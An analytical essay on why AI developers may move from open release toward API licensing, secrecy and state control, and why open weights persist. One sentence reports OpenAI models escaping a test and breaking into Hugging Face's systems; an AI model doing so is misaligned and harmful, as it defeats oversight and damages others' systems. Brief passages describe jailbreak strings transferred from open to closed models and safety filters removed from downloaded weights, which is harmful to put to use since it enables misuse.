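# How AI developers' openness may give way to API licensing, secrecy and government control

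## What openness means in AI and how it can be withdrawn

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers at universities, and later at companies, published their methods, posted papers online for anyone to read and often shared their code. The *openness norm* is the expectation among researchers and developers that they will make methods, code or models available to others.

That norm is under pressure from both companies and governments. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, traced how developers released generative systems (those that produce text, images or sound) between 2018 and 2022, and found that large companies had moved towards keeping theirs closed. In June 2026 the White House ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models, as The New Indian Express reported in *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*.

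A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, which developers call weights. They set these numbers through a long computation called training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But anyone with the finished file, some code and enough hardware can run the model without asking its maker, so much of the argument about openness is about who holds that file.

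### The parts of openness

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", rather than a simple choice between open and closed. In other words, a developer can become more or less open in one respect without changing in the others. Bostrom pointed out that even the most open large laboratories of the time could have been much more open, for example by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

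Bostrom's list of what AI developers can be open about covers scientific ideas and algorithms, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and an organisation's goals and plans. The OECD's *AI openness*, a summary of a primer for policymakers, adds documentation, such as the results of a developer's own tests. Model weights now need their own entry, because a developer can publish them and withhold nearly everything else.

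Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) sorted such items into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of an ethics board). A similar distinction recurs throughout the debate. *Technical openness* means disclosing methods, code, data or weights. *Capability openness* means disclosing what systems can do and what their developers expect next, without the means to reproduce the systems.

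In practice, developers are sometimes open in some ways but not others. A paper often doesn't give readers a working system because, as Krakovna noted, a neural network's results can depend on settings that are hard to recover from the text. Google told the public about its image generator Imagen, and its sister company DeepMind did the same for its language model Gopher, but Solaiman classed both as fully closed because no outsider could use them. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but withheld the training code.

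Different kinds of openness can also work against each other. Bostrom observed that a government can see when and where to intervene if developers are open about capabilities, but has less to seize if they publish their science and code. Developers could therefore become more candid about what their systems do and, partly for that reason, come under tighter state control.

The term "open source" is particularly hard to apply to AI. In ordinary software, the source code is what a programmer edits. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) asked whether the equivalent in an AI model is the training data or the weights produced by training. They offered no definitive test, but divided a model into datasets, code and weights, each with sub-parts that a developer can release or withhold.

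White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, made a different distinction, between how *complete* a release is (which components the developer releases) and how *open* it is (what the licence lets people do with them). The language model BLOOM, built by a research community of over 1,000 people, shows why both terms are needed. Its makers released all the main components, so Solaiman placed it at the fully open end of her scale. But White and colleagues decline to call it open, because its licence restricts how people may use it.

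### From open source to state-run work

Solaiman's scale has six levels: fully open, downloadable, access through a programming interface, access through a hosted application, staged release, and fully closed. Staged release is a timetable for moving a system from one level to another, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, rather than a level itself. The fully closed level should be split into three, because a company's approved customers, its own staff and a state are very different audiences. Dropping staged release and making this split gives seven levels.

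| Step | Who can inspect the model | Who can modify it | Who can copy it | Who can switch it off | Can the developer reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Anyone, including the training code and an account of the data | Anyone | Anyone | Each holder, for their own copy | No |
| Open weights | Anyone, but perhaps only the weights and the code to run them | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | Each holder, for their own copy | No |
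| Gated download | Approved applicants | Approved applicants | Approved applicants, and whoever they pass the file to | Each holder, for their own copy | Only for future applicants |
| API licensing | Customers see only the answers to their requests | Customers, if the developer offers tools for it | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Restricted access | Approved users, usually under the same limits | Approved users, if the developer offers tools for it | The developer | The developer | Yes, unless a government objects |
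| Internal-only deployment | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Classified or state-run work | People the state has cleared | People the state has cleared | The state | The state | No, the state decides |

An *open-source model* meets the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition. Version 1.0 requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, so the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) put releases that include all the training data in a higher tier.

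An *open-weight model* is a model whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the developer withholds other parts. The ministers also split this group by licence: "Open Weights AI" has an open source licence, and "Weights Available AI" has restrictions, for example on commercial use. In both cases, anyone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies remain and people can upload them again. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading model of its day, is small enough to fit on a USB stick (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Open-weight models are also harder to repair. Their developers can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers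 can fix a flaw for every user at once.

Someone who has the file may still be unable to use it, because large models need hardware that few individuals own. *Beyond Release* (2025) focuses on this problem. It distinguishes release (whether a component is available, and to whom) from access, which also depends on resources, usability and utility. "Anyone" in the table therefore means anyone not barred by the developer or the law, even if they lack the hardware.

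Under a *gated download*, the developer checks applicants before giving them the weights. Solaiman judged this an unreliable technical barrier because a recipient can send the file to someone else, though she allowed that it still poses some obstacle. Weights can also leak before the developer releases them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

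Under *API licensing*, customers pay to send requests to a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers. An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. A chatbot on a website works in much the same way but gives users less room to build on it. The developer can control use by watching for misuse, limiting the number of requests and closing accounts. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), but the altered model stays with the developer.

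Some information gets out even when developers withhold it. Solaiman reports that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called *distillation*.

A developer that controls access to a model can withdraw it, and anyone with power over the developer can make it do so. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic said that it could not reliably exclude only foreign nationals, and it closed the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all users. Such an order could not have disabled an open-weight model already running on a foreign university's computers.

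*Restricted access* works the same way but is open to fewer people. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, only about 20 customers could use it at first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

Under *internal-only deployment*, only the company's own staff can use the model. The public may hear of it through a paper or a few hand-picked examples, or may never learn that it exists. The model's weights can still be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

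The last step is *classified or state-run work*. At earlier steps, a developer that has closed a model can change its mind and open it again. Once a state has classified the work or taken it over, only the state can reopen it, and publishing it may be a crime.

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights from circulation once it has published them, so a decision to stop publishing affects only later models. The field can therefore close only as newer, private models overtake the public ones. A promise of future openness is weak because the developer can still change its policy for those later models. As Bostrom put it, a reversible policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI.

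### Three meanings of "licence"

The word "licence" turns up at several of these steps with quite different meanings.

A *software licence* is a set of terms that comes with a file and states what the recipient may do with it. It relies on the threat of legal liability, so it cannot physically stop someone who already has the weights and intends to ignore it. It also fits AI models badly. White and colleagues point out that lawyers designed open-source licences for code, whereas weights are closer to data. In figures they cite, about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, had no licence at all.

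Under *API licensing*, a developer sells use of its model but keeps the model file. Customers receive only the model's answers, so the developer can enforce its terms by ending their access.

A *government licence* is permission that a developer needs before training, releasing or exporting a model. The export-control order against Anthropic worked much like a licence requirement. Two weeks later, the government allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, TechCentral reported in *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

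OpenAI's case is less clear. It held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but strictly speaking it needed no licence, because the request came under an executive order that describes developers' participation as voluntary. Accounts differ on who chose the customers. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the administration had approved them, while TechCentral wrote that OpenAI had shared their details with the authorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, evidently felt that the choice was not entirely his: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

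### The norm and what held it up

A norm is what people in a group expect of one another. It lacks the author and text a rule has, and the formal penalty a rule usually carries. Someone who breaks a norm instead loses reputation, or colleagues who no longer want to work with them. A company can thus abandon a norm without anyone's permission, and it can be hard to say afterwards when the norm ended.

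AI inherited much of its openness from academic science, where the sociologist Robert Merton had identified common ownership of findings as a norm. Around 2015, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at technical conferences and posted it on preprint servers, websites that carry papers before journals review them. According to Bostrom, all four companies also gave away software platforms for building AI systems. Staff and interns took ideas with them when they changed employers. Recruitment may have been the companies' main reason for openness, since able researchers preferred employers who let them publish and build a reputation. The newly founded OpenAI had made openness part of its brand.

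People also defended the norm when they saw a threat to it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to charge for access to its papers. They also note that leading conferences had begun to require code and datasets from authors, so part of the norm was becoming a rule.

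The norm of openness always left developers room to withhold a good deal before anyone could accuse them of breaking it. Whittlestone and Ovadya write that few researchers or laboratories always published systems that others could run, and many left out details needed for straightforward replication. Google said it generally sought to share its research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse.

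It is unclear which pressures could push developers down the steps, and each could push them a different distance. A company that wants revenue from its models can stop at API licensing. Fear of misuse is a reason to go on to restricted access, at least for the most dangerous abilities. Only a state acting on national security has both the motive and the power to take frontier AI to the last step. Developers who gain from giving weights away work against all these pressures, and just one of them with a good enough model can make a capability available to everyone again.

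## The case that growing capability leads developers to close

Three weeks after OpenAI was announced in December 2015, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later its chief scientist, wrote to Elon Musk and two other founders that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came nearer. He took the company's name to promise that everyone would share in the benefits of AI, but thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company. Fortune (2024) reported that his lawsuit accused OpenAI of having become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

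Sutskever was answering an essay that warned against open-sourcing AI. He argued that if AI starts to improve very quickly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. But he also called full sharing the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". OpenAI cut that clause when it quoted him in its post, but VentureBeat printed it. Sutskever therefore gave safety as his reason for closing later and hiring as his reason for staying open until then.

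OpenAI made the forecast public in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It didn't say what would trigger the change or who would decide when to make it.

Academic researchers later developed the argument more fully in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. They use "open-sourcing" to mean making at least a model's design and weights public. They accepted that open release had so far brought large net benefits, but concluded that some future models "will be too risky to open-source, at least initially".

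On this view, the norm of openness suits weak systems. A developer that publishes a weak model gives away little and endangers few people, but as models improve, publishing them gives away more and endangers more people. Developers could therefore become more closed without changing their principles.

### A lead becomes too valuable to give away

Training costs changed OpenAI's plans early. Two of its founders had planned to raise $100 million. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 the founders tried to work out how much computing they would need for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says they concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought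 a non-profit could raise.

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of future profits, according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University.

Investors on that scale expect revenue, and a developer can charge a high price for a model only while customers can't get an equivalent for less. Once the developer publishes the weights, any company with suitable servers can avoid the cost of training and offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, while answering a 750-word prompt with it cost 0.2 to 6 cents.

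A developer's lead also loses its value quickly. By the same paper's figures, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, but by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000. A developer therefore has to earn back its costs before others catch up, and publishing the weights during that period would hurt its sales most. In 2023 Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing for a new leading model cost $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection that this would rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion in the following years.

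An older economic argument supports this. Bostrom notes that a firm that can't keep others from using its ideas struggles to profit from them, so it has less reason to pay for research. Some incentive remains because copying takes time even when it is allowed. But a short head start is much less likely to let a company recover a billion dollars in research costs than a million.

### Release gives more help to dangerous misuse

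Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse certain requests, or by adding filters that block harmful output. People who have the weights can disable these safeguards. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Users can also fine-tune a model to restore an ability its developer trained out, or to add a new one, although this takes suitable data and some skill.

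Open-weight models can help people attack closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used two open-weight models to generate strings of text that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The same strings worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

Defenders of openness reply that publication also helps the people who find and fix flaws. In ordinary software they are often right, because attackers would probably find the bug anyway, programmers can usually fix it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Seger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, expect AI to be different. Developers don't understand how their models work well enough to locate many faults, and their fixes are often partial. Users may not want a new version either,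 because a safety update typically removes something the old one could do.

The harm from losing control of a model depends on what the model can do. If it writes slightly better spam, the harm is tolerable. But if it can help a non-expert make a biological weapon, one successful user may be too many. That user might need to run the model only a few times, so the high cost of running models for millions of customers offers little protection.

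Seger and colleagues called their conclusion about attack and defence tentative. They also wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme risks begin, so their argument was about future models. Developers have raised the alarm too early before. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. But in the same essay he warned that there may be extremely capable models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. GPT-2's harmlessness is poor evidence about how dangerous such a model would be.

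### Rivals and foreign states gain more by copying

A competitor that copies a model saves the money it would have spent developing its own. When a leading model cost a few million dollars to train, a serious competitor could afford to build one. If training costs hundreds of millions, a free copy saves far more, and the copier also avoids paying for the failed experiments that the original developer had to fund.

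Bostrom points out that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Publication is therefore especially useful to an organisation or state that has plenty of hardware but weaker research, because it could close most of the gap by reading published work.

A rival company takes customers from the developer, but copying by a foreign state may do the developer very little harm, because it mainly damages the security of the developer's own country. A purely commercial company would give that damage little weight unless its government made it act, for example with an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The argument about foreign states is therefore partly a prediction about governments, and it is weaker for developers whose governments don't mind such copying.

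Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent distillation, although limiting each customer's requests makes it harder. Developers worry about distillation even when they publish weights. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, forbade using the model's outputs to train other large language models. Such a licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

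### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an option for developers who want to prevent misuse, besides publishing an AI system or keeping it secret. The developer lets people use the system through a controlled channel, which limits what they can do with it and stops them from altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits. Developers usually do this through API licensing, though a company can sell API access with hardly any safety controls.

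Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy and study, and a tool, which does useful work. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

Developers can't allow the good uses of a model and block the bad ones by publishing only part of the information. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was sometimes offensive. The researchers released the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

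A developer that controls access to its model can set rules for how people use it. OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3 generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged a third group case by case, including writing social media posts. It could also change these rules later.

Offering access through an API makes closing much easier to defend, because the developer can say that the public still benefits. The developer also gets paid. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety motives for offering GPT-3 this way. He also noted that running such a service needs infrastructure that many academic laboratories can't afford, so the option favours large companies.

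One objection to structured access is that it gives developers power over everyone else. Shevlane replied that releasing a model lets each user do as they like with it, but gives them no say over how others use it. Wide availability also doesn't always help the weak. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. To limit developers' power, he thought governments or independent bodies should set the rules of access.

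This is a good reply to the claim that open weights are automatically democratic. It is a less convincing defence of what companies actually do, because without such a body the developer makes the rules and has a commercial interest in them. Seger and colleagues raise the related problem that outside researchers may be independent in name while the permissions the developer grants determine what they can study.

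### A simple decision rule

A simple rule can illustrate how these pressures combine. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. A developer releases a model's weights if

**T + C > aV + pH**

*T* is the gain in talent and reputation. Bostrom thought the wish to publish was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers. *C* is the gain from adoption and related sales. A software firm may give away a program to sell support for it. Seger and colleagues add that a developer can easily build outsiders' improvements to its open model back into its products.

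On the other side, *V* is the value of the developer's lead, *a* is the share of it that release would destroy, *p* is the added chance of harm, and *H* is the part of that harm the developer would bear through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

| Developer | T + C | aV | pH | aV + pH | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early leader | 60 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 5 | 35 | Releases |
| Later leader | 100 | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | 50 | 350 | Closes |
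| Follower at the later date | 100 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 50 | 65 | Releases |
| The same follower under a new liability law | 100 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 100 | 115 | Closes |

The gains from release rise from 60 to 100 between the two dates, but the leader still closes because its lead is worth ten times as much as before. Better safeguards wouldn't change this decision, because releasing even a completely harmless model would lose the leader 300 of its lead's value and gain it only 100. With the other numbers fixed, the value of its lead would have to fall from 1,000 to below about 167 before release became worthwhile.

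The follower has little lead to lose, so its decision depends mostly on harm. It releases when *pH* is at its original level of 50 and closes once *pH* passes 85. In the example, a new liability law pushes *pH* past 85 by making the developer pay for more of the damage, which raises *H* without making the model more dangerous.

A developer that bears only a small part of the harm its models cause will release models that society would prefer it to withhold. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that private and societal interests in AI diverge, and that regulation can help reduce the difference (Fortune, 2024). Seger and colleagues recommend liability law, among other measures, because developers may not restrain themselves voluntarily.

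This simplified rule treats release as a yes-or-no choice, but a developer can also gain customers and reputation through an API. *T* and *C* should therefore count only what release would add to those gains, which makes closing more attractive than the table suggests. The rule also leaves out other developers' choices. If a comparable open-weight model already exists, another release adds little to the chance of harm, and the leader has less of a lead to protect. One follower's release could therefore make the next one easier. So the rule predicts that leaders close first, while followers keep releasing unless someone makes them bear more of the risk.

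### Starting open and closing later

The leader in the example drifts from open to closed as its circumstances change. Bostrom considered the same path as a deliberate strategy. If truly advanced AI is still far off, whatever a developer publishes today would probably have spread anyway by the time it matters. Early openness then has immediate benefits and little downside, and the developer can stop publishing when the dangerous stage approaches.

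Because developers can reverse this kind of openness, it is not a credible promise to share. That removes one of the main reasons for favouring openness, the hope that it will keep a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI.

Rivals would notice this too. Bostrom argued that if developers expect a full share in the benefits even when someone else wins, they have less reason to put speed ahead of safety and more reason to cooperate. This only works if they believe they will get that share. Years of published papers won't convince them if the publisher can stop at the end, and Sutskever's email shows that OpenAI expected from the beginning to stop.

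Bostrom suggested that early openness might nevertheless last if a norm took root or if developers made commitments they couldn't easily back out of. Either would make a promise to stay open more believable by limiting developers' freedom to close. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who defends the strategy on safety grounds, because a developer bound by an unbreakable promise would have to publish even a dangerous model.

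OpenAI has since come to promise wide access to AI instead. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that the company wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", but he did not mention publishing research. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that he focused on access for users and did not offer competition among providers as an alternative to concentrated power. The promise of access is also conditional, because Altman could imagine periods when OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He promised to be transparent about when and why the company changes its principles, but this would not give outsiders any power to prevent a change.

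### Telling safety from profit

A leading developer that keeps its weights private both protects its revenue and reduces misuse, so critics have suspected that safety is an excuse. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a media strategy to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya report his criticism and call for established procedures for such decisions, so that laboratories could not cite misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves".

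More recently, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, as private investors and employees gained control. The change is weak evidence about motive, even though it looks bad, because including or removing the word had little or no consequence for the company.

Asking developers about their motives won't reveal much either. Bostrom remarked that most groups probably see themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented, whether or not they are. An executive may sincerely believe a safety argument that is also profitable.

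The more useful cases are those in which concern for safety and desire for profit would lead a developer to act differently. Suppose a model is commercially valuable but harmless, such as one that is very good at translation and little else. Its developer has a commercial reason to keep the weights private but no safety reason. Now suppose an old model no longer attracts customers but could still help someone make a pathogen. A developer that cares only about profit might as well publish it for the goodwill, while one that cares about safety should keep it private.

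By this test, GPT-2 is some evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company withheld the model more than a year before it launched its API, so it had no API sales to protect, though it may have wanted publicity, as Lipton suggested. GPT-3 is much weaker evidence, because by then OpenAI was selling access to the model it withheld.

What a developer still publishes also helps show whether safety is its reason for closing. OpenAI's Charter predicted that the company would publish less ordinary research and that sharing safety research would become more important. If a company cuts back on both, safety can't explain the whole change. The safety explanation is also weaker if the company withholds its weights from the public but sells the same dangerous abilities to any paying customer without checks. Refusing profitable customers, or delaying a product to fix a safety problem, is much better evidence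 of concern than writing about risk.

Behaviour under competition is harder to interpret. In its updated 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, took this to mean that none of OpenAI's safety statements were "carved in stone". He may be right, but the clause is defensible, because withholding a dangerous ability prevents less harm once it is freely available elsewhere. Relaxing the requirements would be consistent with a safety motive if OpenAI dropped only the safeguards that a rival's release had made pointless, but not if it also dropped unrelated ones to catch up.

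Support for regulation is similarly ambiguous. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI called frontier AI safety a matter of national security and backed state laws with "enforceable accountability" for developers that fail to meet their safety responsibilities. A company worried about catastrophe would want such laws, but so would a closed company whose competitors give their models away, if the laws made releasing models more expensive, as liability does for the follower in the table.

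The best evidence would come from decisions that the company's commercial side does not control. OpenAI has such an arrangement on paper. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), a safety committee of its non-profit board can halt model releases, and directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests in those decisions. If the committee blocked a profitable release and published its reasons, its decision would be hard to dismiss as a pretext. If it never blocked a release, that would prove little, because there may have been no release that needed blocking.

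The leader's motive matters less for predicting whether it closes than this dispute suggests, because in the worked example profit alone is enough reason to close. Motive matters more once the company has lost its lead. If it closed for profit, it should then be willing to publish its weights, provided adoption and reputation are worth more to it than any advantage left in keeping them secret. A company that closed for safety should still refuse as long as the model is dangerous.

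## The case that open release will continue

The follower in the worked example keeps publishing its weights because it has little lead to lose. People who expect open release to last start from the same point, and think it hardly matters whether developers still feel bound by the openness norm, as long as some firm always earns more by giving a good model away than by charging for it. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this motive "strategic market openness". He expects openness to stay important in AI, and perhaps to spread, because it results from how leading firms compete.

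### Giving away the model to sell something else

A firm can afford to give away a product if doing so raises sales of another that customers use with it. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, is the clearest example. People who download a free model need hardware to run it, and they can spend on computing what they would have paid for the model. Nvidia also publishes its own open models.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). That implies revenue of only about $150 million a year, so Nvidia is presumably paying for the site's market position. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use Hugging Face and have shared at least 3 million models there (UA.News, *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*).

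Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised to keep Hugging Face open to all models, clouds and makes of chip. Owning the site would give Nvidia a large stake in the survival of open models, but it would also give one company control of their main distribution point. Justice Department officials have asked about that control, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

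Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Huang wrote that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. He wants many people running AI on Nvidia's chips, and closed models serve that purpose too.

Cloud companies can profit in a similar way. Fireworks AI runs and adapts open-weight models for customers such as Uber and Shopify. Inc. Russia reported that in July 2026 the company announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion. This is good evidence that open models can support a large business, though not necessarily for whoever paid to train them. Some developers use licences to limit this problem. Foster notes that Meta's Llama licence allowed free use only by companies with under 700 million users, while Alibaba set the limit for its Qwen1.5 model at 100 million. Such terms let a developer give its model to small firms but not to its largest rivals.

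Meta released its Llama models openly partly because it makes its money from advertising. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that because Meta didn't rely on selling access to models, publishing Llama would not undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. He also wanted to avoid building on a competitor's closed system, having resented the limits Apple placed on Meta's phone apps.

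### Attracting researchers and absorbing ideas

Openness can also help a developer recruit staff, as Sutskever expected it to at OpenAI, and learn from others. A firm's ability to use what others publish about a problem, which economists call absorptive capacity, depends on having its own people working on that problem. Researchers who publish are more likely to hear about other people's work early, because colleagues elsewhere have something to gain by talking to them. Releasing a model can also bring in ideas. After Meta released the first version of Llama in 2023, developers produced many variants, as Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. Meta could then build the best ideas from those variants into its own models.

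The weakest part of the commercial case for openness is the claim that publishing helps a developer recruit researchers and learn from others' work. A leading developer can attract researchers with high pay, plenty of computing power and the chance to work on the best models, and it can read its rivals' papers without publishing its own. As more developers stop publishing, those that remain open also have less research to learn from.

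### Followers and their customers

A developer whose model is second-best will struggle to charge the leader's prices, but it may win users by letting them download and keep the model. Foster's list of major open models up to August 2025 fits this pattern. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral had all published their leading models. Google and OpenAI had published only lightweight models, and Elon Musk's xAI had published only an old one.

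Mistral released Mistral 7B, its leading model at the time, in 2023 under a licence with few restrictions. Mistral has an interest in openness because it can offer European customers a model that they can run themselves and that comes from neither an American nor a Chinese company.

Customers have responded to such offers. Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money, according to the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises more examples from a congressional report of November 2026. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

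The congressional investigators also looked at OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Traffic is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If every closed model on the service were 30 times as expensive as the open-weight models, the open-weight models would receive only about 5% of the spending. Their true share is probably higher, since 30 is the top of the range, but followers can clearly attract many users without earning much of the money.

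OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, August 2026) found that open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in large companies, though many were trying them out. On the other hand, OpenRouter's figures exclude any company that runs a model on its own machines.

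Followers don't need to match the leader to keep these customers. A co-founder of Fireworks argued that most business tasks, such as sorting documents or answering routine enquiries, don't require a frontier model. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but Lindy's decision supports it. But leaders can also compete by cutting prices. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Anthropic charged 20% less for Claude Fable 5.2 than for the previous version.

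### Models that a supplier can't withdraw

Some customers would want open weights even if closed models were equally cheap. Anthropic's customers learned from the order of June 2026 that a government could cut them off. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Schiff, a group of American senators warned that the administration's unpredictable approach gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. If they are right, tighter government control of closed models increases demand for open ones.

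A developer's own rules can have the same effect. In July 2026 OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported that it had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). A manager at the software company SmartBear told Kulp he was looking at open models because a closed developer might one day launch a product that competed with his.

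Governments have similar worries about relying on foreign companies. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan wrote that three providers accounted for about 88% of American companies' API use, and argued that investing in domestic open-weight models was a matter of economic sovereignty. He works for Reflection, which develops such models. Some governments began funding open AI software years earlier. Under its 2021 AI strategy, France funded the developers of scikit-learn, a free software library for machine learning, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*.

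Open weights give a company only partial independence, because it still depends on somebody to publish the next version. Foster points out that few developers release their full training data, so users generally can't recreate a model or keep it at the leading edge by themselves. Many customers also rent servers from a host, which they have to trust. One host, Fireworks, disclosed two security breaches in autumn 2026 in which attackers reached customers' data.

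### Who is lobbying for open weights

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models, which it suspected of copying American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others responded with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights promote competition and free customers from depending on a single provider, and they asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They conceded that developers lose control of their weights once they release them.

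The letter began with 25 signatories, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. By August it had more than 200, including Mistral, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic had not signed, although it too opposed a blanket ban, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

Signing did not commit anyone to publish anything. OpenAI could sign and still keep its best models closed, so the list of signatories is better evidence of opposition to new laws than of future releases.

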